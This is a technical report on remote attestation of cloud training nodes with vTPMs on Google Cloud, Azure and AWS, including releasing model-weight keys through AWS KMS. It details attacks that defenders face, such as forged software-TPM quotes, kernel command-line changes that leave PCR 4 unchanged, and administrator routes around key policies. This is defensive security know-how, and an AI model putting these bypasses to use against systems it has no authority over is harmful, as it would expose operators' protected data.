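The key check in step 4 is easy to skip. Zhang's *vTPM Remote Attestation on Confidential Virtual Machine* demonstrates the library's `gotpm verify debug` command and warns that the command doesn't check the attestation key's certificate. Without that check, an attacker with root access to the node could start a software TPM, extend it with the hashes of a clean boot and return its quote. The library even includes an interface to a TPM simulator. The forged quote would have the right nonce and PCR values and a valid signature, but the signing key would not be the one that Google's API returns for the node.

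A certificate would let a verifier check the key without calling the API. The API has a field for the certificate, but Google Cloud notes that the field can be empty, and Google's sample output shows only public keys. For Confidential VMs, whose memory the processor encrypts, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM vTPM non-volatile storage contents* lists attestation key certificates stored in the vTPM. According to older developer notes mirrored by Hack Liberty, Google's vTPM had no certificate for its endorsement key, so there was no chain of trust to check.

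Zhang also shows a shortcut in which a Google service checks the evidence and returns a signed token. The sample server checks the token's signature and validity period, confirms that the token describes an AMD SEV guest (a type of Confidential VM) on Google's cloud, and then releases a secret. It prints the instance's name but doesn't compare it with an expected one, and it doesn't check any PCRs. As written, it would give the secret to any such guest that could reach it with a valid token, including another tenant's. A real server would have to check the instance's name and measurements against expected values before releasing a storage key.

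### Google's signed firmware measurements

Google publishes signed reference values for its firmware, called launch endorsements, but only for Confidential VMs that use AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. On these machines, the processor measures the firmware at launch and includes the result in a signed hardware report. The signing tool's main author, deeglaze, explains in *gce-tcb-verifier* that the endorsements cover Google's own version of EDK2, an open-source firmware toolkit.

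Anyone who has a hardware report from the instance can check its firmware as follows:

1. Take the 384-bit firmware measurement from the report.
2. Use it as the file name to download the matching endorsement from Google's public storage bucket.
3. Check the endorsement's signature against Google's published root certificate.
4. Confirm that the measurement is among the signed values. The expected value depends on the number of virtual processors under SEV-SNP and can depend on the amount of memory under TDX, so one firmware build has several.
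5. Use the digest in the endorsement to download the firmware file, then hash the file and compare the result.

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* gives commands for steps 1 to 4 on an Intel guest. A successful check shows that the instance started with firmware that Google signed. It also gives an outside researcher the exact file to examine for flaws or back doors, which the check itself doesn't rule out.

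An ordinary Shielded VM has no hardware report, and its PCR 0 records the code's version instead of its hash. A tenant could download and study the same public files but would have no measurement showing that its node was running one of them.

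## Azure Trusted Launch

Trusted Launch is Microsoft Azure's equivalent of Google's Shielded VM. Both combine Secure Boot with a vTPM. Google checks the measurements by comparing a node's PCRs with those from an earlier boot of the same node, while Azure sends a quote to a verification service that returns a signed token.

Microsoft introduced Trusted Launch to prevent bootkits and rootkits, malware that runs with the kernel's privileges and can hide from antivirus software. It became generally available in November 2021 (khyewei, 2021, *Announcing general availability of Azure Trusted Launch for virtual machines*). Microsoft's *Trusted Launch FAQ* lists the same two threats and kernel-level malware. All three attack the guest, and none involves Microsoft's host software.

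### What a Generation 2 VM gains

Trusted Launch is available only on Azure's Generation 2 VMs, which start through the UEFI firmware that Secure Boot needs. Older Generation 1 VMs start through a BIOS, but a tenant can upgrade them. Trusted Launch costs nothing extra, and the tenant can switch on its parts separately.

With Secure Boot on, Microsoft requires signatures on the boot loader, kernel and kernel drivers. A VM whose image fails the check doesn't start. If only a driver fails, the VM can start without it, and Microsoft's security-monitoring service, Defender for Cloud, raises a low-severity alert. On a training node, the rejected driver could be the GPU driver, which would leave the VM running but unable to train models.

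Each VM also gets its own vTPM, which Microsoft says runs in a secure environment "outside the reach of any VM". This isolation is meant to protect the vTPM from malware in a guest, but it doesn't protect it from the host, whose software runs the vTPM.

Microsoft is bringing Trusted Launch to companies' own servers, and that version gives some idea of the host's role. IlSoftware.it's *Windows Server protegge le VM Hyper-V prima dell'avvio con Trusted Launch* describes a July 2026 test build of Windows Server in which the host encrypts each VM's vTPM state with a separate key and stores the key locally. As in IBM's prototype, this prevents someone who copies the VM's files to another machine from reading the vTPM state, but the original host can still read it. Microsoft may do this differently on Azure.

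The vTPM can also lose keys on VMs that use an ephemeral OS disk, a boot disk on the host's local storage. Microsoft warns that keys the vTPM created or sealed after the VM's creation may not survive reimaging or "service healing", Azure's automatic recovery from faults. A node that sealed its storage key in the vTPM could then be unable to open its data. The tenant therefore needs a copy of the key elsewhere, or a verifier that can release it again.

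Microsoft also says the vTPM measures the VM's whole boot chain, including drivers. This may not cover the GPU driver on Linux, because measuring a separately loaded module into the PCRs may require something like the Integrity Measurement Architecture.

Windows guests can also use virtualization-based security, in which the hypervisor isolates a region of memory from the rest of Windows. One feature that uses it checks kernel drivers before they load and blocks later changes to their code. Another, Credential Guard, lets only privileged system software access login secrets. Both help against malware that gets in after boot, but they depend on the hypervisor and don't help a Linux training node.

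### Which VMs have it by default

In August 2023, Trusted Launch became the default for VMs created in Azure's web portal, as Microsoft announced in *Trusted launch as default for VMs deployed through the Azure portal* (2023). It became the default for VMs created with PowerShell and the command-line tool that November, according to Microsoft's *Trusted launch as default for VMs deployed through PowerShell and CLI* (2023).

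A tenant that needs hundreds of identical nodes is more likely to create them from a template, a file that describes the machines. It is less clear whether Trusted Launch is the default for templates. In June 2026, Microsoft's main page called Trusted Launch the default for new Generation 2 VMs, but further down it described the default for template deployments as a preview and advised against using it for production. Petri's *Microsoft Makes Trusted Launch the Default for New Azure Gen2 Virtual Machines*, a trade-press article, has since reported that this default is generally available.

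Petri's account is probably the current one, but the difference matters little in practice. According to Petri, a tenant using Azure's own templates, Terraform (a widely used deployment tool) or Azure's programming libraries must also register the subscription once. Otherwise, a template with no security settings still creates a VM without Trusted Launch.

| How the tenant creates the VM | Trusted Launch when the tenant specifies no security type |
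|---|---|
| Azure portal | On since August 2023 |
| PowerShell or command-line tool | On since November 2023 |
| Templates, Terraform or programming libraries | On only after the tenant registers its subscription, and only if the image, disk and VM size all support it |

AjKundnani (2025), of Microsoft, explains the conditions in the last row in *[Preview] Trusted launch Default for new Azure virtual machine, Scale set*. If the image, disk or VM size doesn't support Trusted Launch, the deployment still succeeds but produces ordinary Generation 2 VMs. For example, if a tenant registers its subscription and then creates 200 nodes from a custom image that Azure has not validated for Trusted Launch, the deployment reports success, but none of the nodes has Trusted Launch.

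A tenant can avoid relying on the default by putting the settings in the template:

```
"securityProfile": {
  "securityType": "TrustedLaunch",
  "uefiSettings": {
    "secureBootEnabled": true,
    "vTpmEnabled": true
  }
}
```

Azure can't apply Trusted Launch to a VM whose image isn't marked as supporting it, so explicitly requesting it should produce an error instead of an unprotected node.

According to AjKundnani, a tenant who builds custom Trusted Launch images with Packer or Azure's own image builder has to opt the build VM out of the Trusted Launch default. The machine that produces the image for the whole cluster then has no Trusted Launch record of its own boot. An intruder on that machine could alter the image before anyone measures it, so the tenant has to protect the machine in some other way.

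Existing VMs stay as they are until the tenant upgrades them. In its documentation for Azure in China, Microsoft says the upgrade turns on the vTPM but not Secure Boot, and strongly recommends turning on Secure Boot too.

### From the quote to the alert

Checking the measurements takes the Guest Attestation extension, a program that runs inside the VM, as well as Secure Boot and a vTPM. Microsoft requires Secure Boot and the vTPM to be on before the tenant can install the extension. If a VM meets these requirements but lacks the extension, Defender for Cloud makes a low-severity recommendation to install it.

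Once the extension is in place, the evidence takes this route:

1. After the VM boots, and periodically from then on, the extension gets a quote from the vTPM. It sends the quote and the boot log to Azure Attestation, Microsoft's verification service.
2. Azure Attestation checks the evidence and turns it into claims, which are individual statements about the VM.
3. It compares the claims with a policy. If they satisfy the policy, it puts them in a token and signs it.
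4. Defender for Cloud shows the result to the tenant and raises a medium-severity alert if attestation failed.

The periodic checks can catch a VM that has rebooted into different software, but not an attack on the running kernel.

A compromised guest might also stop the extension from sending anything, so the tenant should treat a missing result as a failure and check for nodes that have stopped reporting as well as for alerts.

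### Why attestation fails

Microsoft gives two causes of failure. The first is that the boot log, or other evidence, doesn't match a trusted baseline, which may mean that the VM loaded untrusted software. Microsoft doesn't explain on that page who sets the baseline or which registers it covers, so it is unclear whether a node would fail if it booted an old but correctly signed kernel, or the right kernel with `init=/bin/sh` on its command line. A tenant can find out by booting a test node each way.

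The other cause is that Azure Attestation can't confirm the quote came from that VM's own vTPM. Microsoft suggests that malware may be intercepting traffic to the vTPM, for instance to return a genuine quote from a clean node.

Attestation also fails whenever Secure Boot is off, even if nobody has tampered with the VM. On GPU nodes, some Linux drivers require the tenant to turn Secure Boot off. If it is off on all 200 nodes of a cluster, all 200 fail attestation, so a node with a malicious boot loader looks like the other 199.

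Microsoft says that a tenant that has to keep Secure Boot off can suppress the alert to avoid false positives, but this also removes the warning. The tenant would do better to check the PCRs itself, because the vTPM still records them when Secure Boot is off.

Microsoft rates a failed attestation as medium severity but describes boot attestation alerts as informational. The alerts appear in Defender for Cloud but not in the separate Defender portal, so a security team that watches only the portal will miss them. An alert can also arrive after the node has joined the training run, as can a failed result from Google's integrity monitoring. To keep an unverified node out, the tenant has to withhold something the node needs, such as its storage key, until its attestation evidence passes verification.

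### Using the token in a tenant's own service

The tenant could run a key server that releases a storage key only to a node with a valid token. A program on the node would request the token from Azure Attestation and pass it on. Microsoft describes how a receiving service can establish that the token is genuine:

1. The key server downloads Azure Attestation's signing certificates from an address that the service publishes, and uses them to check the token's signature. The certificates are self-signed, so no outside authority vouches for them.
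2. It can then check that the verifier runs in an SGX enclave, an area of memory that an Intel processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The signing certificate contains a quote from the enclave.
3. It hashes the public key that signed the token and compares the result with a field in the enclave's quote. A match ties the key to the enclave.
4. It compares a value called MRSIGNER, also in the quote, with the one Microsoft gives for Azure Attestation. The tenant has to request this value through Azure support.

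MRSIGNER identifies who signed the enclave's code but not the exact version, so Microsoft can update the code without changing the value. When Microsoft does change the value, it gives two months' notice before using the new one and retires the old one a month later. A key server has to accept both values during that month, or it may reject valid tokens.

These checks establish who issued the token, but the key server must still check the claims. Microsoft's overview of Azure Attestation doesn't list the claims in a Trusted Launch token, so a tenant should decode one from a test VM before writing any rules. At a minimum, the key server must check which VM the token describes, when Azure Attestation issued it, and whether Secure Boot was on. To confirm that the node booted the tenant's own kernel, it also needs the PCR values or a claim that depends on them.

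The tenant can put some of these rules in Azure Attestation by creating its own attestation provider, a separate configuration of the service with a policy the tenant writes. The service then issues tokens only for evidence that satisfies the policy. During a regional outage, Azure sends attestation requests to a second region without changing the address. Existing connections fail, so a node should retry before treating the error as a failed attestation.

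Microsoft put quote checking, policy evaluation and token signing in the enclave to keep its own staff out of those operations. This makes it harder for an employee to issue a false token for a VM that failed attestation. But Microsoft also runs the host and the vTPM that produce the evidence. If someone altered the host so that the vTPM signed false PCR values, the enclave would receive a correctly signed quote and could issue a valid token.

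### Checking quotes without Azure Attestation

A tenant can replace Microsoft's verifier with its own, which needs the vTPM's attestation key, a certificate for that key, and reference measurements. Microsoft's documentation for Azure's confidential VMs places the attestation key at handle 0x81000003 and its certificate at index 0x01C101D0 in the vTPM's permanent memory. Ordinary Trusted Launch VMs may use the same locations, which a tenant can check by reading them on a test VM.

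The rest follows the usual exchange, except that the certificate has to lead back to Microsoft instead of a chip maker.

The verifier also has to link the key to a specific node. If the certificate shows only that the key belongs to some Azure vTPM, the tenant can record each node's public key when it creates the node and accept only that key afterwards. This works only if the node is uncompromised when the key is recorded, because an intruder who already controlled it could supply the key of another Azure VM.

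The tenant can calculate reference measurements for the boot loader and kernel from its own image, but getting them for the firmware is harder. Microsoft's main Trusted Launch page lists neither expected PCR values for Azure's firmware nor signed endorsements like those Google publishes for its Confidential VMs. A tenant can record PCR 0 on several nodes and look for one that differs, but this would not detect a back door in the firmware of every node, because all the values would match.

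Replacing Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates changes PCR 7 on Azure VMs, as it does on Google's. Microsoft (2026) tells tenants with Windows VMs to install the 2023 certificates. Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate updates for Linux on Azure virtual machines* (2026) warns that Linux VMs may have trouble starting if the tenant doesn't apply the certificates in time. As on Google Cloud, the tenant has to reseal any disk keys tied to the old PCR 7 value. The tenant should also update one node first and give the new value to its verifier, which would otherwise reject correctly updated nodes.

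Intel (2025) shows how an outside service, its Trust Authority, can also verify evidence from an Azure vTPM, including which kernel the VM loaded and which files it measured while running. The tutorial requires a confidential VM with Intel's TDX, so it doesn't show that the service accepts quotes from ordinary Trusted Launch VMs. On an ordinary VM, an outside verifier would replace Azure Attestation, but the quote would still come from a vTPM on Microsoft's host.

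## AWS NitroTPM and EC2 instance attestation

EC2 instance attestation, which AWS added in September 2025, lets a tenant make a node's access to the tenant's data depend on the node's measurements. It builds on NitroTPM, the vTPM that AWS has offered since 2022. The Key Management Service (KMS), which holds the tenant's encryption keys and uses them on request, can compare a node's measurements with expected values and refuse to decrypt anything for a node that doesn't match. The built-in checks on Google Cloud and Azure instead produce a result or an alert, which can arrive after a node has joined the training run.

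### NitroTPM before 2025

AWS made NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot generally available on EC2, its virtual machine service, in May 2022 (AWS, *Announcing the general availability of NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot*, 2022). NitroTPM follows the TPM 2.0 standard, so it offers measured boot, quotes and sealing. AWS doesn't charge extra for it.

A tenant enables NitroTPM through the Amazon Machine Image (AMI). AWS's *Amazon EC2 Now Supports NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot* explains that the tenant sets `--boot-mode uefi` and `--tpm-support v2.0` when registering the image, and can't change either setting on an instance after launch. In 2022, AWS's Windows images came with these settings but its Linux images didn't, so a tenant had to register its own image to use NitroTPM on Linux training nodes.

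As on Google Cloud, a replacement node created from a disk snapshot can't unseal a disk key that the failed node sealed in its vTPM.

The larger problem was checking quotes. Chandrashekar's *Deep dive into NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot support in Amazon EC2* explains that AWS sets up an endorsement key inside each NitroTPM when it creates the instance. But early users had no certificate for that key or for the attestation key that signed quotes. Edgeless Systems ran into this with Constellation, its software for running protected clusters, and wrote in *Amazon Web Services attestation* that "we have to blindly trust the key".

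As a partial substitute, Constellation also checked the instance identity document, a description of the instance that AWS signs. That document doesn't contain the NitroTPM's key, so an attacker with root access to a node could send the node's genuine identity document with a software TPM's quote showing a clean boot.

AWS (2024) partly closed the gap in May 2024 with an API that returns an instance's public endorsement key. A verifier can request the key with `aws ec2 get-instance-tpm-ek-pub` (AWS, *Retrieve the public endorsement key for an EC2 instance*) and then use the usual encrypted challenge to tie an attestation key to that instance. This works without a certificate, but the tenant has to run the challenge for every node. The November 2024 version of Constellation's *nitrotpm* package (pkg.go.dev, 2024) still carried a warning that AWS offered no way to verify the key, though this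 may have been out of date, since the API had existed for six months.

### The attestation document

EC2 instance attestation replaces the TPM quote with an attestation document. The NitroTPM generates the document, and AWS's Nitro hypervisor signs it. The signing certificate chains to a root certificate that AWS publishes, so a verifier can check the document without asking AWS about each instance or sending a challenge.

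A program on the node requests the document with the command `nitro-tpm-attest`. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* defines these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `module_id` | ID of the Nitro hypervisor module that issued the document |
| `timestamp` | Time of creation, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 (UTC) |
| `digest` | Hash function behind the PCR values, which is SHA-384 |
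| `nitrotpm_pcrs` | PCR numbers and their values at the time of creation |
| `certificate` | Certificate for the key that signed the document |
| `cabundle` | Certificates that link the signing certificate to AWS's root |
| `public_key` | Optional: a key with which the receiver can encrypt its reply |
| `user_data` | Optional: up to 1,024 bytes of other data that the node wants signed |
| `nonce` | Optional: the verifier's random number |

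The node supplies the last three. The public key lets the verifier encrypt a secret in its reply so that only a program with the matching private key can read it. However, the hypervisor's signature doesn't show which program on the node supplied the key. Any program that can use the NitroTPM can request a document containing its own public key.

KMS validates documents itself. A tenant that runs its own verifier has to carry out four steps:

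1. Decode the document from CBOR, a compact binary format, into a signed-message structure called COSE_Sign1.
2. Extract the attestation document, which is the payload of that structure.
3. Verify the certificate chain. The bundle lists the root first, whereas some software expects the signing certificate first, so the verifier may have to reverse the order. Every certificate must be within its validity period, and the root must be the one AWS publishes. AWS gives the root's fingerprint so that tenants can check their copy.
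4. Verify the document's signature with the public key in the signing certificate.

In step 3 of its instructions, AWS tells verifiers to turn off certificate revocation list checks. If an attacker stole a signing key, a verifier following these instructions would accept forged attestation documents until the key's certificate expired.

The root certificate's name refers to Nitro Enclaves, an older AWS feature that runs a small isolated virtual machine beside an instance. Enclaves also have attestation documents, but their PCRs have different meanings. For example, an enclave's PCR 0 holds the hash of the whole enclave image. A verifier that accepts AWS's root certificate should therefore confirm that the PCR values come from the `nitrotpm_pcrs` field.

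The four steps establish only that the document is genuine. Any AWS customer can obtain a genuine document from its own instance, so the verifier still has to check the nonce and compare the PCRs with reference measurements.

Even if NitroTPM had the key-confusion flaw disclosed in August 2026, a false attestation key wouldn't be enough to forge an attestation document, because the hypervisor signs these documents with a different key.

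### Covering the root file system with one measurement

On an ordinary Linux image, the boot PCRs cover the loader and kernel but not the thousands of programs on the disk, so an attacker could replace the training program without changing them. An attestable AMI, the second part of AWS's system, is an image whose boot measurement depends on the contents of its root file system. Each part of the image ties the next one to that measurement.

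The kernel, the initial RAM disk and the kernel command line are in one file, called a unified kernel image. The UEFI firmware hashes this file into PCR 4 and runs it. A change to any of the three changes the hash.

The root file system is read-only, and AWS's *Attestable AMIs* recommends the erofs format for it. Changes that programs write to `/etc`, `/run` or `/var` stay in memory and disappear at the next restart, so the node always returns to the state the tenant measured.

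A Linux feature called dm-verity reduces that file system to one hash. It divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block, packs the hashes into new blocks and hashes those, until only one hash remains. Suppose the root file system is 10 GiB, each block is 4 KiB and each hash is 32 bytes, so that one block holds 128 hashes:

```
data blocks:      2,621,440
blocks of hashes:    20,480
                        160
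                          2
                          1  ->  root hash
```

The root hash is in the kernel command line, inside the unified kernel image. When the kernel reads a block from disk, it hashes the block and checks the result up the hash tree to the root hash.

If an intruder changes one byte of the training program on the disk, the hash of that block no longer matches and the kernel does not return the data. The intruder could recalculate every level of the hash tree to get a matching root hash, but the kernel would still use the old root hash from its command line. Replacing that would change the unified kernel image, and therefore PCR 4. So PCR 4 covers the whole root file system without the firmware having to read it.

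The measurement doesn't cover other disks. A training node has to keep its checkpoints and datasets on separate storage, so they can change without affecting PCR 4.

The tenant builds the image with Amazon Linux 2023 and KIWI NG, an open-source tool that builds images from a written description. During the build, `nitro-tpm-pcr-compute` calculates the expected PCR values from the unified kernel image, as AWS's *Compute PCR measurements for a custom AMI* describes. The tenant therefore has its reference measurements before any node boots, whereas Google's baseline comes from the first boot.

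These reference values, like any others, would include a back door that someone had already planted on the build machine, but a reproducible build can expose one. The forum post *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS* describes a builder based on Nix, another packaging tool, that produces bit-for-bit identical images from the same description. A second team could rebuild the image on a separate machine and compare the PCR values. A difference would indicate a problem on one of the machines. Matching values wouldn't rule out a back door in the source code that both teams used.

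### Choosing which registers to check

AWS recommends two kinds of policy for attestable AMIs. One checks PCRs 4 and 12 and accepts one exact image. The other checks PCR 7 and accepts every image signed under the tenant's certificate.

A verifier should check PCR 12 along with PCR 4 because the firmware can pass additional command-line options to the unified kernel image at startup. These options aren't part of the image file, so they don't affect PCR 4. The boot code in the image hashes them into PCR 12 instead. If there are none, PCR 12 stays at zero.

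For a PCR 7 policy, the tenant signs the unified kernel image with its own key and configures the image's Secure Boot settings to accept only the matching certificate. The firmware then starts only software signed with that key.

Suppose the tenant has released five images and discovers that the third has a vulnerable kernel. Under a PCR 4 policy, the tenant deletes that image's value from the accepted list. Under a PCR 7 policy, all five images produce the same value because they accept the same certificate, so anyone who can still launch the third image can obtain the key. To exclude that image, the tenant must create a new certificate, re-sign the current image, put the new PCR 7 value in the policy and restart its nodes from the new image.

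| | PCR 4 and PCR 12 | PCR 7 |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy accepts | Listed images only | Any image signed under the certificate |
| Work for each new image | Add its PCR 4 value to the policy | Sign it |
| Work to exclude an old image | Remove its PCR 4 value | Replace the certificate |
| What an attacker needs to get a malicious image accepted | Permission to change the policy, or control of the build | The signing key |

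A tenant that trains one model for months on the same image has little reason to choose PCR 7, but one that releases a new image every few days may prefer it, provided the people who manage the nodes can't access the signing key.

Neither policy checks the firmware. PCR 0 and PCR 1 would normally cover it, but AWS controls that early boot code and keeps both registers constant so that its updates don't break tenants' policies. A tenant therefore can't tell which firmware version a node runs or whether AWS has changed it since the last boot. If AWS had fixed a firmware vulnerability on only half the cluster's nodes, the attestation documents wouldn't show which half. On Google Cloud, PCR 0 at least contains a version number.

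The other registers also depend on the firmware, because it measures the unified kernel image. Altered firmware could run a malicious kernel and extend PCR 4 with the hash of the correct one. PCR 4 is therefore reliable evidence about the tenant's image only if AWS's firmware measures the image it actually runs.

### Releasing the key to the model weights

A tenant usually encrypts a model's weights outside KMS with a data key, encrypts the data key with a KMS key that never leaves KMS, and stores the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key together. To read the weights, a node has to send the encrypted data key to KMS for decryption.

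Two AWS engineers demonstrated how attestation can protect a model in a talk that Kazuya published as a machine transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*. They used Mistral 7B, an open language model with a file of about 4 GB. The model's owner published the encrypted file, and a GPU instance in a customer's account could decrypt it only if the instance booted the approved image. A company can protect a model on its own training nodes in the same way.

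The tenant first builds an attestable AMI without Secure Boot. The build produces a PCR 4 value, here called V, and a PCR 12 value of zero, which is 96 zeros in hexadecimal. The tenant then writes a key policy. AWS gives a full sample, and the central part for this example would be:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": ["kms:GenerateDataKey", "kms:Decrypt"],
"Resource": "*",
"Principal": {"AWS": "<role of the training nodes>"},
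"Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
  "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR12": "<96 zeros>",
  "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": "<V>"
}}
```

The role is an AWS identity that the tenant assigns to its nodes. A request must come from that role and include an attestation document with both PCR values. An administrator who uses the role from a laptop has no such document, so KMS denies the request. Requiring the role also excludes other AWS customers, who could get a document with the same PCR values by launching a copy of the image.

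The first node calls `GenerateDataKey` with an attestation document, and AWS returns two copies of a new data key, one encrypted to the node's public key and the other under the KMS key. The node decrypts the first copy and uses it to encrypt the weights, then stores the second copy beside them, so none of the tenant's staff needs to handle the data key in plaintext.

Later, another node needs those weights:

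1. The node boots. The firmware hashes the unified kernel image into PCR 4, which reaches V. The firmware passes no additional options, so PCR 12 stays at zero.
2. A program on the node generates an RSA key pair and keeps the private key in memory.
3. The program runs `nitro-tpm-attest` with the public key and receives a signed attestation document.
4. It sends KMS a `Decrypt` request with the encrypted data key, and puts the document in a parameter called `Recipient`.
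5. KMS checks that the document is genuine, that the request comes from the permitted role, and that PCRs 4 and 12 match the policy.
6. KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the public key from the document. AWS specifies that the result goes in a field called `CiphertextForRecipient` and that the usual plaintext field is empty.
7. The program decrypts the data key with its private key, and then decrypts the weights.

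KMS encrypts its reply to the node's public key, so someone who intercepts the reply can't read the data key without the private key in that node's memory. KMS doesn't use the nonce, according to AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025). Replaying an attestation document would still gain an attacker little, because KMS would encrypt the reply to the original node's public key.

Any node that boots the approved image under the right role can obtain the data key, so a replacement node needs nothing from the failed node's NitroTPM. This avoids the sealing problem described earlier.

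Suppose one of the tenant's administrators wants to copy the weights. They can change the image's UEFI variables, the settings the firmware reads at startup. Since Secure Boot is off, they can add a boot entry with a command-line option that disables the dm-verity check. They can also replace a program on the root disk with one that saves the data key, and then launch a node.

The firmware hashes the same unified kernel image as before, so PCR 4 still reaches V. The boot code then adds the administrator's option to the kernel command line and records it. If D is the digest of the added text, PCR 12 changes from zero to:

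```
PCR12 = H(0 || D)
```

The kernel starts without checking the root disk, and the altered program runs. The program asks for an attestation document and gets one with a valid signature and the right value in PCR 4. But PCR 12 is no longer zero, so KMS refuses the decryption request and the weights stay encrypted.

| | Approved node | Node with the added option |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 4 | V | V |
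| PCR 12 | 0 | H(0 \|\| D) |
| KMS policy that checks only PCR 4 | Releases the data key | Releases the data key |
| KMS policy that checks PCR 4 and PCR 12 | Releases the data key | Refuses |

The attack would have worked against a tenant whose policy checked only the PCR 4 value from AWS's measurement tool. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute may allow kernel command line modification by an account operator* (2025), versions of the tool before 1.1.0 didn't output PCR 12, which left such policies with no protection against added kernel command line options. The December 2025 advisory rated the problem medium severity because the attacker needs administrator rights.

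Upgrading the tool doesn't correct a key policy the tenant has already written, so the tenant has to add the PCR 12 condition. Alternatively, the tenant can turn on Secure Boot, which makes the boot code ignore added options, and check PCR 7.

### Ways around the key policy

The condition on the PCRs protects the data key only if no other statement allows decryption without it. If a tenant creates a KMS key without writing a policy, AWS applies a default policy that gives the tenant's whole account full access to the key. Administrators can then give themselves permission to decrypt without an attestation document. They can still do this if the tenant adds a statement requiring attestation but leaves the default one in place.

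AWS suggests changing the default statement to allow every action except `Decrypt`. An administrator could still get the data key in at least two ways. They could use `ReEncrypt` to have KMS encrypt the data key under a different KMS key that they are allowed to decrypt with, or use `PutKeyPolicy` to remove the PCR condition. A tenant that wants protection from its own administrators therefore has to restrict these actions too, for example by putting the KMS key in a separate AWS account that the people who run the cluster can't manage. In the demonstration with Mistral 7B, the model's owner controlled the KMS key, so the customer who ran the instance couldn't change the policy.

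If the approved image includes an SSH server, an administrator can log in after the node has obtained the data key and copy the key from memory, and all the PCRs will still match. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises tenants to remove all interactive access, block connections with a firewall inside the instance, and keep file systems read-only. The image in the talk that Kazuya transcribed left out OpenSSH and the agents for AWS's remote-login services. On a training cluster, removing interactive access also prevents engineers from logging in to investigate a failed run, so the tenant has to decide in advance which logs the nodes send out.

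PCRs 4, 7 and 12 describe only the boot, so comparing them with reference values can't show whether the system was compromised later. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running kernel can generate a new key pair, request an attestation document with the original PCR values and obtain the data key from KMS. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* therefore goes too far in claiming that a tenant can use the comparison to confirm that only trusted software is running.

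A node can limit the damage from a compromise by extending PCR 12 with an arbitrary value once it has all the keys it needs. Its later attestation documents will no longer match the policy, so KMS will refuse further requests until the node restarts. An attacker could still copy any keys already in memory, but couldn't use the node to obtain others.

Tenants can also use a spare register to record files that a node loads after booting. In the demonstration, the instance hashed the model's weights and extended the hash into PCR 15, so the customer could check which model the instance was using. A training node could do the same with its dataset or training script. A malicious program could load one file and extend the hash of another, so the verifier has to check PCR 15 together with PCR 4, which identifies the image that contains the measuring program.

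CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, includes the PCR values from attested requests, according to AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM*, so a tenant can search it for nodes that present unexpected values. The tenant should also set alerts for changes to the key policy and for any decryption without an attestation document, because either could mean an administrator has bypassed the PCR condition.

A tenant that doesn't want AWS to hold the key can run a key server outside AWS. The server sends each node a nonce, validates the attestation document, checks the PCRs and encrypts the data key to the node's public key. AWS then couldn't release the key through KMS, but the server would still rely on a document that AWS's hypervisor signed.

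## Using these features on GPU training nodes

Before a tenant can attest a training node, the machine type has to offer a vTPM. Most of the machines that the three providers rent out for large training runs do:

| Provider and feature | Training machines that support it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AWS NitroTPM | P5, P5e, P5en, P6-B200, P6-B300, P6e-GB200, Trn2, Trn2u | P6e-GB300 was not on the July 2026 list |
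| Azure Trusted Launch | ND family | NDasrA100_v4 and NDm_A100_v4 |
| Google Shielded VM | A3, A4, A4X | A4X Max, a bare-metal instance |

The Trn2 machines use AWS's own AI chips instead of GPUs, and AWS (2025) states that EC2 instance attestation works with both.

These lists change. By July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* included P6e-GB200, which was missing from the April version. A press release carried by Zawya announced the newer P6e-GB300, but the July list didn't include it. Tenants should check the list before launching a cluster, because they can't add NitroTPM to the instances afterwards. In July, AWS still had no ready-made Linux image with NitroTPM.

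Google Cloud's *Install GPU drivers* states that its Secure Boot procedures work on every GPU machine type. But A4X machines have Arm processors, and the Ubuntu images named in the manual procedure are for x86 processors, so a tenant planning an A4X cluster should test the procedure on one node first.

### Why Secure Boot rejects the GPU driver

Linux distributors sign the modules they ship with their kernels, but usually not NVIDIA's driver, which is a kernel module from outside the distribution. Many installations also compile the driver on the node with DKMS, a tool that rebuilds modules for each new kernel, so nobody can sign the result in advance. With Secure Boot on, a kernel that requires signed modules won't load an unsigned driver, so the node boots but can't use its GPUs.

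According to Google Cloud's *Modifying Shielded VM options on a VM instance*, one reason Secure Boot is off by default is that it is incompatible with unsigned drivers. To turn it on, a tenant can install a driver that the distributor has signed, or sign the driver and make its nodes accept the key.

Google's procedure for signing the driver has five steps:

1. The tenant generates a private key and a matching certificate.
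2. It creates a temporary VM with Secure Boot off. This VM needs about 40 GB of disk space but no GPU.
3. It copies the key pair to the VM, and Google's script installs the driver and signs its modules. The tenant then erases the key files, which must not end up in the finished image.
4. It creates an image from the VM's disk and adds its certificate to the image's list of accepted certificates, beside Microsoft's.
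5. It starts GPU nodes from this image with Secure Boot on.

An automated version of the script does all of this in up to 30 minutes, according to Strzelczyk and Eidelman. To check the result, the tenant starts one GPU node and runs `mokutil --sb-state`, which shows whether Secure Boot is on, and `nvidia-smi`, which fails if the driver hasn't loaded.

The private key for signing drivers needs strong protection because its certificate goes into db, the list that the firmware uses to check boot loaders. Someone who steals the key could sign a malicious boot loader as well as a driver. Google's sample certificate is valid for 36,500 days, about 100 years. The temporary VM holds the key while Secure Boot is off, so the tenant should restrict access to that VM and store the key elsewhere afterwards.

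Adding a certificate to db also changes PCR 7, so the tenant has to give its verifier the new value. Because a kernel module is built for a particular kernel, a kernel update can require a newly signed driver and another image.

On Ubuntu, the tenant can avoid managing a key by installing a driver that Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, has signed. Canonical may not have released a signed version of the latest NVIDIA driver yet. Google suggests removing DKMS afterwards, so that nobody installs an unsigned module by mistake.

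Azure's rules depend on the distribution and where the driver comes from. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, and GRID drivers are mainly for virtual workstations.

| Driver on an Azure Linux VM | Secure Boot |
|---|---|
| Canonical-signed NVIDIA driver on Ubuntu | Can stay on |
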